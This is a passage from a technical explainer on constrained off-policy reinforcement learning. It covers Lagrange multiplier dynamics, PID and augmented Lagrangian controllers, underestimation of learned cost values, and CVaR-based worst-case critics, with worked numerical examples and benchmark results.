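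In practice, critics do not train in complete sweeps. A neural network generalises between states, which may remove the error faster, but its slow target network delays the correction. An off-policy combined critic must also recompute r − λc for every stored transition it samples. If the buffer stored r − λc instead, it would mix rewards computed with many different values of λ.

Separate critics avoid this delay because neither of their targets contains λ, so the actor's next update uses the new value. Like a combined critic, both must still adapt when the actor changes its behaviour in response. Separate critics also allow different discount factors for reward and cost, as in the setup of Jiang, Zhao and colleagues. However, the algorithm has another network to train, and that network's errors are multiplied by λ. At λ = 10, an error of 0.5 in the cost estimate changes the actor's objective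 by 5.

### Why the multiplier must move slowly

The multiplier rule assumes that J_c is the cost of the best policy for the current λ. After each change in λ, the actor needs time to find that policy. If λ changes again too soon, J_c reflects the actor's response to an earlier value, and the multiplier is adjusted for a problem that the actor may already be correcting.

Tessler and colleagues, who cite Borkar's 2005 work as an earlier use of multipliers, express the requirement through two step sizes that shrink over time. Let η₁(k) be the multiplier's step at update k and η₂(k) the actor's. The conditions are:

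Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ [η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²] < ∞, η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0

The infinite sums let the multiplier and the actor's parameters move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. The last condition makes the multiplier change so slowly that it is almost constant while the actor learns. Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the actor satisfy all three conditions, and after a million updates the multiplier's step is about 250 times smaller than the actor's. RCPO adds a critic that changes faster than the actor.

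Under these conditions and some standard assumptions about stability and noise, Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy within the limit. They also assume that gradient descent on the cost never gets stuck at a policy that violates the limit. The result does not guarantee the highest return. Practical algorithms usually keep their step sizes constant, which breaks the conditions, so the proof does not cover them directly.

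Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that when the multiplier adjusts slowly, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the cost oscillates

A slow multiplier can also overshoot. λ keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then λ is too high, and the cost continues to fall. λ then starts to decrease, but it is too low by the time the cost rises back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task for a four-legged robot, where the cost and the multiplier stayed a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training.

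A simplified model shows where the cycle comes from. Let e = J_c − d be the excess cost, and suppose it falls at a rate of a for each unit by which λ exceeds its correct value λ*. Treating the updates as continuous gives:

de/dt = −a(λ − λ*) and dλ/dt = ηe, so d²e/dt² = −aη e

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. With a = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a cycle lasts about 628 updates. If the excess cost swings between +10 and −10, the multiplier swings by 1 in either direction. Increasing η tenfold shortens the cycle to 199 updates but does not stop the oscillation.

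Stooke and colleagues, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, derive a more general equation in which the curvature of the reward and cost, as functions of the policy's parameters, can damp the oscillations. With enough damping, the oscillations die out. But when the policy is a neural network, the curvature isn't guaranteed to have the right sign.

Liu and colleagues suggest another cause in off-policy learning. Most of the early experience comes from unsafe policies, so the reward critics may be unreliable once the actor reaches safe behaviour, and their errors may lead the actor back to unsafe behaviour.

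Oscillation makes the final policy depend on when training stops. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, SAC-Lag's final policies had an average cost of 195.3 with a standard deviation of 389.3. These figures are consistent with one of five training runs breaking the speed limit on almost every step and the other four hardly ever breaking it.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

In control engineering, the ordinary multiplier rule is an integral controller, because it responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues extend it to a PID controller, which also responds to the current error (the proportional term) and to its rate of change (the derivative term). The off-policy version of Jiang, Zhao and colleagues combines this controller with SAC:

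λ = max(0, K_p ẽ + I + K_d D)

I ← max(0, I + K_i e)

D = max(0, J_c(now) − J_c(ℓ updates ago))

The error e is J_c − d, and ẽ is a smoothed version of it. The coefficients K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of each term. When K_p and K_d are zero, λ follows the ordinary rule with η = K_i.

Suppose the limit is 2.5, the integral term I has reached 2, and the cost has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 over the last ℓ updates. With K_p = 0.5, K_d = 1 and no smoothing, the multiplier is 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, while under an integral controller it would still be close to 2. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it does not subtract from the penalty on unsafe actions when the cost falls.

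In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction:

d²e/dt² + aK_p de/dt + aK_i e = 0

With the values above, K_p = 0.2 makes the excess settle as fast as possible without oscillating. In Stooke and colleagues' general equation, the proportional term likewise can only add damping. They warn that the derivative term, which anticipates changes, may cause instability. On DoggoButton1, the full controller damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit, though their agents used PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

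Off-policy results are less consistent. Liu and colleagues tested PID control on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, where it lowered the final cost of SAC-Lag on four and raised it on the other four. It prevented the failure on HalfCheetah, where the cost was 3.0, but doubled the cost on Hopper from 17.1 to 34.1. With TD3, it lowered the cost on five of the eight tasks. Liu and colleagues used the OmniSafe library's default settings, and a controller with three coefficients may need tuning for each task.

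### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian achieves a similar effect by changing the actor's objective. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. For a single cost limit, the actor maximises:

J_r − (1/2ρ) [max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))² − λ²]

The coefficient ρ > 0 sets the strength of the extra penalty. Differentiating shows that the actor faces an effective price of:

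max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))

With λ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and a limit of 2.5, the effective multiplier is 3 when the cost is 4.5 and 1.5 when the cost is 1.5. It changes as soon as the cost does, like the output of a proportional controller. After updating the actor, the algorithm sets λ to the effective multiplier, so λ gradually replaces the penalty's contribution.

A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would leave a permanent violation. If keeping to the limit requires a penalty of 4 per unit of cost and ρ is 0.5, the quadratic penalty reaches that rate only when the cost is 8 units over the limit. Raising ρ shrinks the violation but makes the optimisation harder, whereas with a multiplier ρ can stay moderate.

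The quadratic term also breaks the tie in the corridor at λ = 3.69. The penalty is lowest when the cost equals the limit of 0.27, so taking the short route on 30% of trips becomes the only optimal policy. If the agent takes the short route on 40% of trips, its cost rises to 0.36. With ρ = 1, the effective multiplier then rises to 3.78, which makes the long route better again.

Stooke and colleagues compare this penalty with their proportional term. Both add the same kind of friction, but the quadratic penalty also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the cost and can counteract that friction. They also consider the proportional term simpler to add because it leaves the policy gradient of the Lagrangian unchanged.

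### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier gives expected cost the same weight in every state. That suits a limit on the average, but a designer may want the expected future cost to stay low from each state separately, which requires a multiplier for every state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent these multipliers with a neural network λ(s), which outputs the multiplier for any given state.

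Earlier methods trained such networks by ordinary gradient ascent, and the oscillations got worse. An update that raises the price near one hazard also raises it at similar but safe states. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, later training can erase the high price there. Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, therefore combines a quadratic penalty with a different way of training the network. For each sampled state it calculates a target:

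λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ F(s))

F(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s. At ρ = 2, a state with a multiplier of 1 and F(s) = 0.3 has a target of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the target, much as a critic learns from Bellman targets.

Since cost is never negative, F(s) is never negative, so under this rule the multipliers could never fall. In practice, Zhang and colleagues tolerate an expected discounted cost of 0.1 to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. Subtracting this tolerance lets the multipliers fall again in safe states. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 corresponds to one certain unsafe step 229 steps ahead, or to a one-in-ten chance of an immediate unsafe step.

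SAC-ALaM, the version built on SAC, trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate to make underestimating the risk less likely. It updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy steps, taking five small gradient steps each time. The penalty coefficient ρ grows by 1% whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution, but they assume exact function approximation, a return that is concave in the policy, and costs that are convex in it. They acknowledge that the usual way to obtain concavity and convexity, by working with visit frequencies, is hard to extend to a separate constraint for every state. The example with two doors showed that return need not be concave when an agent averages two policies.

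Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. It achieved the best overall combination of return and cost, ahead of SAC-Lag, a PID version, a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent and four other methods. SAC-Lag and the gradient-trained version oscillated strongly, while PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return. The size of SAC-ALaM's advantage is hard to state because they published most of these results as curves and rescaled each task's scores in their summary.

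An ablation gives clearer support for the regression. Training the network by gradient ascent instead, while keeping the quadratic penalty, increased oscillations and reduced performance. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, because the robot needed more distance to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster robot leaves a hazard sooner.

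### Guiding the actor towards a safer action nearby

Once a policy is within the limit, an ordinary multiplier falls, which weakens the penalty that keeps the policy there. To address this, Liu and colleagues' safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC) adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall. It applies when, according to the cost critic, there is a safer action close to the one the actor proposes.

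For each sampled state, the method generates small random changes Δa to the actor's action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and includes the option of no change. It then selects the change with the lowest score:

0.1 · ‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d)

The first part favours small changes, measured by the sum of their absolute values, and the second counts any predicted cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 2.5, ĝ is zero and the current action has a predicted cost of 3.0. Making no change scores 0.5. A change of 0.1 that lowers the cost to 2.7 scores 0.21, and a change of 0.2 that lowers it to 2.5 scores 0.02. The method selects the change of 0.2 because it has the lowest score.

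The actor's loss then includes a penalty of μ times the distance between its own action and the selected one. μ rises whenever the selected change is nonzero and otherwise stays the same, so the penalty still applies if the policy becomes unsafe again. Half of the final loss uses the guided action and half uses the ordinary SAC-Lag or TD3-Lag objective. The search takes place only during training and never alters the actions the robot carries out.

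Liu and colleagues tested both versions on eight tasks with a limit of 25, using five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The table gives average return and cost.

| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC-SGPC | TD3-Lag | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
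| Hopper, velocity | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Walker2d, velocity | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

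Both SGPC versions kept their average cost below the limit on every task, while SAC-Lag exceeded it on four and TD3-Lag on three. The effect on return depended on the base algorithm. SAC-SGPC had a higher return than SAC-Lag on five tasks, but TD3-SGPC had a lower return than TD3-Lag on seven, often by a small margin. Average costs far below 25 also mean the agents left much of their allowance unused, which a second multiplier that never falls would tend to cause.

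SAC-SGPC kept its advantage over SAC-Lag under stricter cost limits. With a limit of 5 on Walker2d, SAC-Lag had a return of 578 and a cost of 10.4, while SAC-SGPC had a return of 2,601 and a cost of 0.08. The penalty on the distance to the safer action appears to be essential. Without it, SAC-SGPC's return on Walker2d under the standard limit fell from 2,831 to 861, and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0.

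Some of the gains may still be due to luck. On PointGoal1, SAC-SGPC returned 25.6 with the standard setting of 64 candidate actions, but only 19.5 to 20.0 with 16, 256 or 1,024. The standard deviation at those three settings was about 10, which is consistent with one run in five earning almost nothing. SAC-Lag's result on this task has the same pattern, so a single failed run could explain its lower return.

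The multiplier λ in SGPC also responds to the predicted cost of the guided action, which is lower than the predicted cost of the actor's own action. λ therefore rises more slowly than the actor's behaviour requires, and μ has to compensate. Neither multiplier helps if the cost critic wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe, because the search then leaves the action unchanged and λ may fall.

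## Why learned cost values come out too low

The actor is trained to choose actions with a high predicted reward and a low predicted cost. Some actions have these predictions only because the critics are wrong, so the actor tends to choose actions whose reward the critics overestimate and whose cost they underestimate. Overestimates of cost are then less likely to offset the underestimates, so an agent can appear to stay within its cost limit while exceeding it.

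### How the actor finds the errors

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost biases the cost estimate downwards, just as choosing the action with the highest estimated reward biases the reward estimate upwards. If two actions both have a true discounted cost of 3, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the lower estimate averages 2.5. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 2. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this bias as the reason off-policy methods with a multiplier underestimate cost.

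When the multiplier λ is 0, the cost critic has no effect on the actor's updates, so training doesn't favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. As λ rises, low predicted costs influence the actor more, so the underestimation tends to be worst when the agent has trouble staying within its cost limit. SAC-Lag counters overestimated rewards by using the lower of two reward estimates, but it has only one cost critic and so no similar correction for underestimated costs.

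Reusing old data makes the errors larger because the critic has to extrapolate when few stored transitions contain actions similar to the one the current actor would take next.

The Bellman target then carries each error back to earlier states. Suppose the choice of next action lowers the estimate by 0.01 at every step. With γ = 0.99, these errors add up to 0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99. This is large compared with a discounted limit of 2.5, which corresponds to 25 units of cost in 1,000 steps. A policy with a true discounted cost of 3.4, or about 34 units per episode, would have an estimated cost of 2.41 and appear to meet the limit.

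Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost on both example tasks, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison, with 1,000 episodes, for two on-policy methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a PID-controlled multiplier. Both consistently underestimated cost, so old data cannot be the only cause.

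The same error does more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. If a reward critic adds 5 to the value of every action, their ranking stays the same. Wu and colleagues point out that a cost estimate also has to be right in absolute terms, because a small error can put it on the wrong side of the limit and move the multiplier λ in the wrong direction. Even if the algorithm updates λ from the measured cost of episodes, the actor still uses the critic's estimates to choose between actions.

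Experience corrects underestimates of cost more reliably than overestimates. When the critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent takes the action, incurs the cost and stores the experience in its buffer, so the error tends to be corrected in time, though only through actual violations. An overestimate can persist because the agent avoids the action and may never discover that it is safe.

### How the choice of critics sets the caution

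Suppose λ = 2 and, for one action in one state, two reward critics predict 10 and 12 and two cost critics predict 3 and 5. The value the actor receives depends on how the algorithm combines these four numbers.

| Critic design | Calculation | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reward, single cost critic (the one predicting 3) | 10 − 2 × 3 | 4 |
| Average reward, average cost | 11 − 2 × 4 | 3 |
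| Lower of two combined critics | min(10 − 2 × 3, 12 − 2 × 5) | 2 |
| Lower reward, higher cost | 10 − 2 × 5 | 0 |

If a safe alternative is worth 2.5, an agent with a single cost critic takes the risky action, while an agent that combines two cost critics takes the safe one, even with the same penalty weight and data. Using the higher cost estimate instead of 3 lowers the risky action's value as much as raising λ from 2 to 3.33 would. But the extra caution applies only where the cost critics disagree. If both predicted a cost of 3, the action would be worth 4 under either design.

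The choice also affects the multiplier λ. With a cost limit of 4, an estimate of 3 lowers λ and an estimate of 5 raises it.

For combined critics, the result depends on how the reward and cost errors are paired. If the critic that predicts a reward of 10 predicted a cost of 5, and the other predicted a cost of 3, the combined values would be 0 and 6, and the lower one would be 0 instead of 2. Taking the lower reward and the higher cost always gives a value no higher than the lower combined value, because it uses the worse estimate of each.

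Safe methods that train two cost critics, such as SAC-ALaM, use the higher of the two estimates, because TD3's rule of taking the lower one would select the more optimistic cost. This may not be enough if the actor has many actions to choose from. In the example with errors of +1 or −1, using the higher estimate changes the average error for the chosen action from −0.5 to about +0.1 when there are two actions, but only from −1.0 to about −0.9 when there are ten. Ten fully independent errors are unrealistic, because a neural network makes similar errors for similar actions, but a robot with continuous controls also has far more than ten actions to choose from.

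### Too much caution in a combined value

The lower of two combined estimates can be too low, which may harm learning as much as underestimating cost harms safety. Markowitz and colleagues studied this problem in tasks with "mixed-sign" rewards, which combine positive terms for progress with negative terms for cost. They tested SAC, TD3 and their own algorithm, OPAC2, on 24 Safety Gym configurations, each with a different combination of robot, task, obstacles and penalty weight. They trained each algorithm five times per configuration.

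SAC and TD3 typically earned high rewards only when they nearly ignored cost. Their combined critics underestimated the true value in all tasks with the Point and Car robots, while the errors for the four-legged Doggo varied in direction. A combined value that is too low means that the critic underestimates reward, overestimates cost or both, whereas a separate cost critic usually underestimates cost.

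The agents' early behaviour fits this pattern. Markowitz and colleagues compared the change in each agent's cost with the change in its reward over the first 200,000 steps. SAC and TD3 tended to give cost more priority than OPAC2 did, and they matched OPAC2's final performance only when their early balance was similar to OPAC2's. The researchers suggest that off-policy agents fixate on whichever part of the reward an unskilled agent can improve most easily. For a clumsy robot among obstacles, that may well be avoiding contact rather than reaching goals. However, the comparison measures the imbalance relative to OPAC2, and the correlation does not prove that the value errors caused it.

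One remedy was to reset the networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer. The new critics then learn from all the stored experience from the start, without carrying over what the old critics learned from the earliest data. Resetting reduced the critics' errors on transitions held out from training, and it sometimes enabled SAC and TD3 to learn tasks they otherwise failed. They often still performed worse than OPAC2, though, and Markowitz and colleagues warn that resetting may be unsuitable when the cumulative cost of training matters.

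To train its actor, OPAC2 draws an action from the current policy and compares its estimated value with the average for that state. If the average is 10, the update makes an action valued at 12 more likely and one valued at 8 less likely. SAC and TD3 instead follow the slope of the critic towards actions with higher estimated values, which can lead them to the critic's errors. A large error still distorts OPAC2's update when the actor happens to draw the affected action, but the actor does not follow the slope towards such errors.

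In the constrained version, which uses separate critics for reward and cost, Markowitz and colleagues set the cost limit at half the cost of an on-policy agent that ignored safety. SAC, TD3 and OPAC2 all reached this limit, and OPAC2 earned the highest return in every environment. The multiplier was adjusted using the measured cost of the latest epoch, so errors in the cost critic could not make a violation look acceptable. In such a design, a poor cost critic may mainly reduce return.

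OPAC2 also differs from SAC in its entropy bonus, activation functions and use of a single critic per signal, so its advantage may not come only from the new actor update. But on ten control tasks without mixed-sign rewards, its overall performance was worse than SAC's and similar to or slightly better than TD3's.

### An upper confidence bound on cost

With separate critics, an algorithm can be cautious about cost without also being more pessimistic about reward. Wu and colleagues do this in CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), an extension of SAC. CAL trains several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound:

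Q_c^UCB = mean of the cost estimates + k × their standard deviation

Suppose six critics predict costs of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so at k = 0.5 the bound is 3.41. For the two estimates of 3 and 5 from the earlier example, the bound is 4.5 at k = 0.5 and 5 at k = 1, where it equals the higher estimate. The designer can therefore use k to set how cautious the bound is, from the average of the estimates to their maximum or beyond.

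The bound protects against errors that differ between critics. If all six have the same error, for example because the buffer contains hardly any contacts with hazards, the standard deviation is small and the bound is too low. Something like this happened early in training on PointButton2, where the bound did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task.

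CAL uses the bound both to train the actor and to update the multiplier, and it adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. Wu and colleagues expect the bound and the penalty to help each other. The penalty reduces oscillations, so the policy stays in roughly the same region and collects more data there. The critics' estimates then differ less, and the bound comes down towards the true cost, which lets the agent use more of its allowance without any change in k. In their measurements, the standard deviation of these estimates did fall towards zero during training, and the bound approached the measured cost. They also prove that a strong enough penalty makes the policy and multiplier settle near a local optimum, assuming continuous updates.

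Wu and colleagues tested CAL with six random seeds on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, including Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They used six cost critics for Safety Gym and four for the speed-limited robots, and set k to 0.5 on every task except PointPush1, where it was 0.8. The off-policy baselines were SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier (SAC-PIDLag), WCSAC, which limits CVaR instead of the average cost, and CVPO, which first computes an improved policy within the cost limit and then fits the actor to it.

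CAL clearly outperformed all three when data were scarce, and it had far fewer violations during training. Its return was comparable to that of the best on-policy methods, which trained for five million steps. None of the five on-policy methods stayed within the limit on every task, though one of them, IPO, earned a higher return than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks.

CAL made 20 network updates per environment step on most tasks, while the other off-policy methods mostly used lower default rates, so Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on Hopper and PointButton2 with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step for every method. More updates improved the other methods' returns but not their compliance with the cost limit, which suggests that extra training alone does not correct underestimated costs.

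With the caution removed (k = 0), CAL had significantly more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 it still exceeded the limit at the end of training. Without the quadratic penalty, its performance oscillated severely. The number of critics mattered less, although using more critics helped more on the difficult CarButton2 task than on Hopper or PointButton2.

A further test used an online advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers. The aim was to maximise their total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. The platform could update the policy only once a week, so a policy with underestimated costs would have kept making the same mistakes for days. The table shows results for the third and fourth weeks and includes CUP, an on-policy method, for comparison.

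| Method | Week 3: payments / violation rate | Week 4: payments / violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
| CUP | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
| CAL | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest violations in both weeks. Its violation rate of over 17% would still be unacceptable if violations caused physical harm. Wu and colleagues rescaled the payments to protect commercial data, so the payment ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps.

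### A memory of unsafe states

Disagreement between critics says little about a danger that they all underestimate. Gao and colleagues use a more direct source of information, the places where the agent has already incurred costs. Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores these unsafe states and charges the agent an additional "intrinsic" cost when it comes near them. The cost critic's target becomes:

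y = c + βc_I + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here c_I is the intrinsic cost and β is its weight. To calculate c_I, the method compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers using a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between states. It then finds the stored unsafe states nearest to the current one. Each of these states contributes 0.001 / (l² + 0.001), where l is its distance from the current state. The method adds up these contributions, takes the square root and normalises the result to get c_I.

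An unsafe state contributes 0.91 at a distance of 0.01, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, and only 0.001 at a distance of 1. Before normalisation, the intrinsic cost is 0.30 when one unsafe state is at a distance of 0.1, and 0.95 when ten are at that distance. The intrinsic cost rises before the agent reaches the hazard, so the critic gets a signal of danger in states where the real cost is still zero.

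A permanent extra charge would make the agent avoid safe states that resemble dangerous ones. MICE therefore adjusts β after each update:

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε / c_I))

In this rule, n is the number of updates, α is the critic's step size, and ε is the estimated cost minus the true cost. The true cost is unknown, so the method approximates it with the discounted cost of recent trajectories. Suppose β = 1, α = 0.1, c_I = 0.5 and the critic's estimate is 2 units too low. Before multiplication by γⁿ, the rule raises β to 1.4. If the estimate were 2 units too high, the rule would lower β to 0.6.

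The factor γⁿ shrinks the intrinsic cost as the number of updates, n, grows. Gao and colleagues need this for their proof that the critic converges. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. Applied as written, the rule would remove nearly all of the correction after a few hundred updates, even if the critic still underestimated the cost.

Gao and colleagues report that MICE significantly reduced violations while performing comparably to existing methods. But they tested it with on-policy methods, and it depends on on-policy training. Its memory holds unsafe states visited by the previous policy, and these stay relevant because each update keeps the new policy close to the old one. An off-policy agent has a much larger record of unsafe states in its replay buffer, but its current policy may no longer go near many of them. MICE also needs violations to fill its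 memory, so it can discourage the agent from repeating a harmful mistake but cannot prevent the first one.

### Predicted costs below zero

Costs are never negative, so a policy's expected cost can't be either, but a neural critic with an unrestricted output can still predict a negative value. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) report an extreme case in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. While they were preparing SAC-Lag as a baseline for their own method, its cost critic fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The upper limit is the discounted cost of incurring a cost of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. The agent's return collapsed in the same run.

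They explain that the actor minimises λQ_c, which has no lower bound. In a simple model, it takes little to start such a collapse. Suppose the true cost is zero everywhere, the critic predicts −1, and the actor can always find a next action whose predicted cost is 2% further below zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × (−1.02) = −1.0098, lower than the estimate it replaces. After about 685 repetitions, the estimate reaches −800. If the actor could find only a 1% lower prediction, discounting would more than offset the decrease and the error would slowly shrink.

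At λ = 2, a predicted cost of −800 adds 1,600 to the actor's objective. The actor can then raise its objective far more by lowering the predicted cost than by doing the task, which is consistent with the collapse in task return. This version of SAC-Lag adjusted the multiplier based on the measured cost of episodes, so a drop in the critic's estimate did not directly lower the multiplier.

Simsir and colleagues solved the problem by flooring the cost critic at zero. One way to do this is to change the target to:

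y = c + γ max(0, Q_c(s′, a′))

Flooring the critic's target at zero stops negative predictions from spreading to earlier states. Flooring the value used to train the actor is less straightforward, because the cost gradient is zero wherever the prediction falls below the floor. This is harmless if the action is safe, but if the critic has wrongly predicted a negative cost for a dangerous action, the actor gets no signal to avoid it.

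The floor is easy to add, and there is little reason to leave it out when costs cannot be negative. But in Wu and colleagues' advertising task, the cost is minus the advertiser's revenue, so a floor at zero would erase the signal. The floor also does not correct errors within the possible range. If the true cost is 3.4 and the critic predicts 2.4, the floor changes nothing, and the agent still appears to respect a limit of 2.5. Evidence for the floor's benefit is limited, because Simsir and colleagues mention the collapse in a single sentence and do not compare full sets of runs with and without the floor.

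RADPO uses a safety critic that always predicts a number between 0 and 1, based on how likely the next cost is and how soon it will come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost that is certain to occur in ten steps has a value of 0.35. The prediction doesn't reflect how large the cost is or how often it recurs, so RADPO uses the measured cost of whole episodes to adjust the multiplier.

### The return given up to caution

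This caution can reduce return, because an algorithm that overestimates cost rejects some policies that are within the limit. Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, k is 0.5 and the cost critics have a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate must then stay at or below 2.0, so if that average is correct, the agent uses at most 20 of its 25 permitted units per episode. In the corridor, where the limit is 0.27, leaving 0.05 unused lowers the best expected return by 0.18, or about 3%.

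Wu and colleagues' experiments partly support the objection. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost, but very large ones also limited the return. The trouble SAC and TD3 had with mixed-sign rewards also gives the objection some support, since their combined values were too low and they learned little unless they almost ignored cost.

However, returns should be compared only among policies that meet the limit. Without its safety margin, CAL exceeded the cost limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1, so any extra return it earned there came from the violation. The margin also shrinks as the critics improve. If their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.2, the agent in the example above can use 24 of its 25 units.

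A better cost critic can raise the return. Markowitz and colleagues added a second cost critic to the constrained versions of SAC and TD3, and both algorithms then achieved higher reward at a similar cost in every environment they tested. They do not state how they combined the two estimates, so the gain may have come from more accurate cost estimates rather than more cautious ones.

The right amount of caution probably depends on the task and the training setup. Wu and colleagues set k to at least 0.5 throughout, but when Simsir and colleagues ran CAL on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, they set it to zero on nine of them and gave no reason for the change. They also made only 0.25 updates per environment step and used random layouts instead of fixed ones in the navigation tasks. At k = 0, CAL uses the plain average of its cost critics, so the results on those nine tasks do not show how well its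 upper confidence bound works.

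## Constraining rare large costs instead of the average

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still do serious harm in a few episodes. Suppose an agent incurs no cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 400 in each of the other five. Its average cost is 20, which meets a limit of 25. An ordinary multiplier treats this policy like one that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, because it responds only to the average.

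Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad episodes directly. The designer chooses a risk level ε, and CVaR_ε is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. At ε = 0.1, the worst ten episodes in the example are five that cost 400 and five that cost nothing, so CVaR_0.1 is 200, eight times the limit. At ε = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the highest possible cost. The general formula is:

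CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the level that the cost C stays at or below with probability u.

Since costs are never negative, CVaR_ε is at most the average cost divided by ε, and in the example it equals this bound. A designer who can limit only the average would therefore have to limit it to 2.5 to guarantee that CVaR_0.1 stays within 25.

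Limiting the tail can also change which policy is best. In the corridor, a limit of 0.27 on the average cost lets the agent take the short route on 30% of trips. If the same limit applies to CVaR_0.1, it can take that route on only 3% of trips, and the agent's return falls from 5.78 to 4.88. The third route, which costs 0.27 on every trip and returns 5.0, is then the best choice.

### Learning a distribution of costs

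An ordinary cost critic predicts only the expected discounted cost. A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of the discounted cost, so it also learns how the cost varies. Li and colleagues explain that safe methods often use distributional critics because costs are rare, which makes the tail of the distribution important to learn.

The critic is trained by quantile regression. For the 0.9-quantile, the loss weights an error by 0.9 when the sampled target lies above the estimate and by 0.1 when it lies below. The upward and downward corrections balance when nine in ten targets lie below the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.9-quantile.

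The targets come from a distributional form of the Bellman equation, in which C(s, a) is the random discounted cost and both sides have the same distribution:

C(s, a) = c + γ C(s′, a′)

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic represents the cost from the next state by four equally likely values: 0, 0, 2 and 10. The targets are then 1, 1, 2.98 and 10.9, and training compares each current quantile estimate with all four. Their average is 3.97, which is the target an ordinary critic would use. The CVaR averages only the highest targets, giving 6.94 for the worst half and 10.9 for the worst quarter.

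### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced worst-case soft actor-critic, which replaces the expected cost in SAC-Lag with a CVaR. Their first version assumes that the discounted cost has a Gaussian distribution. One network learns its mean Q_c and another its variance V_c, and together they give the CVaR, written Γ:

Γ(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)) / ε] √V_c(s, a)

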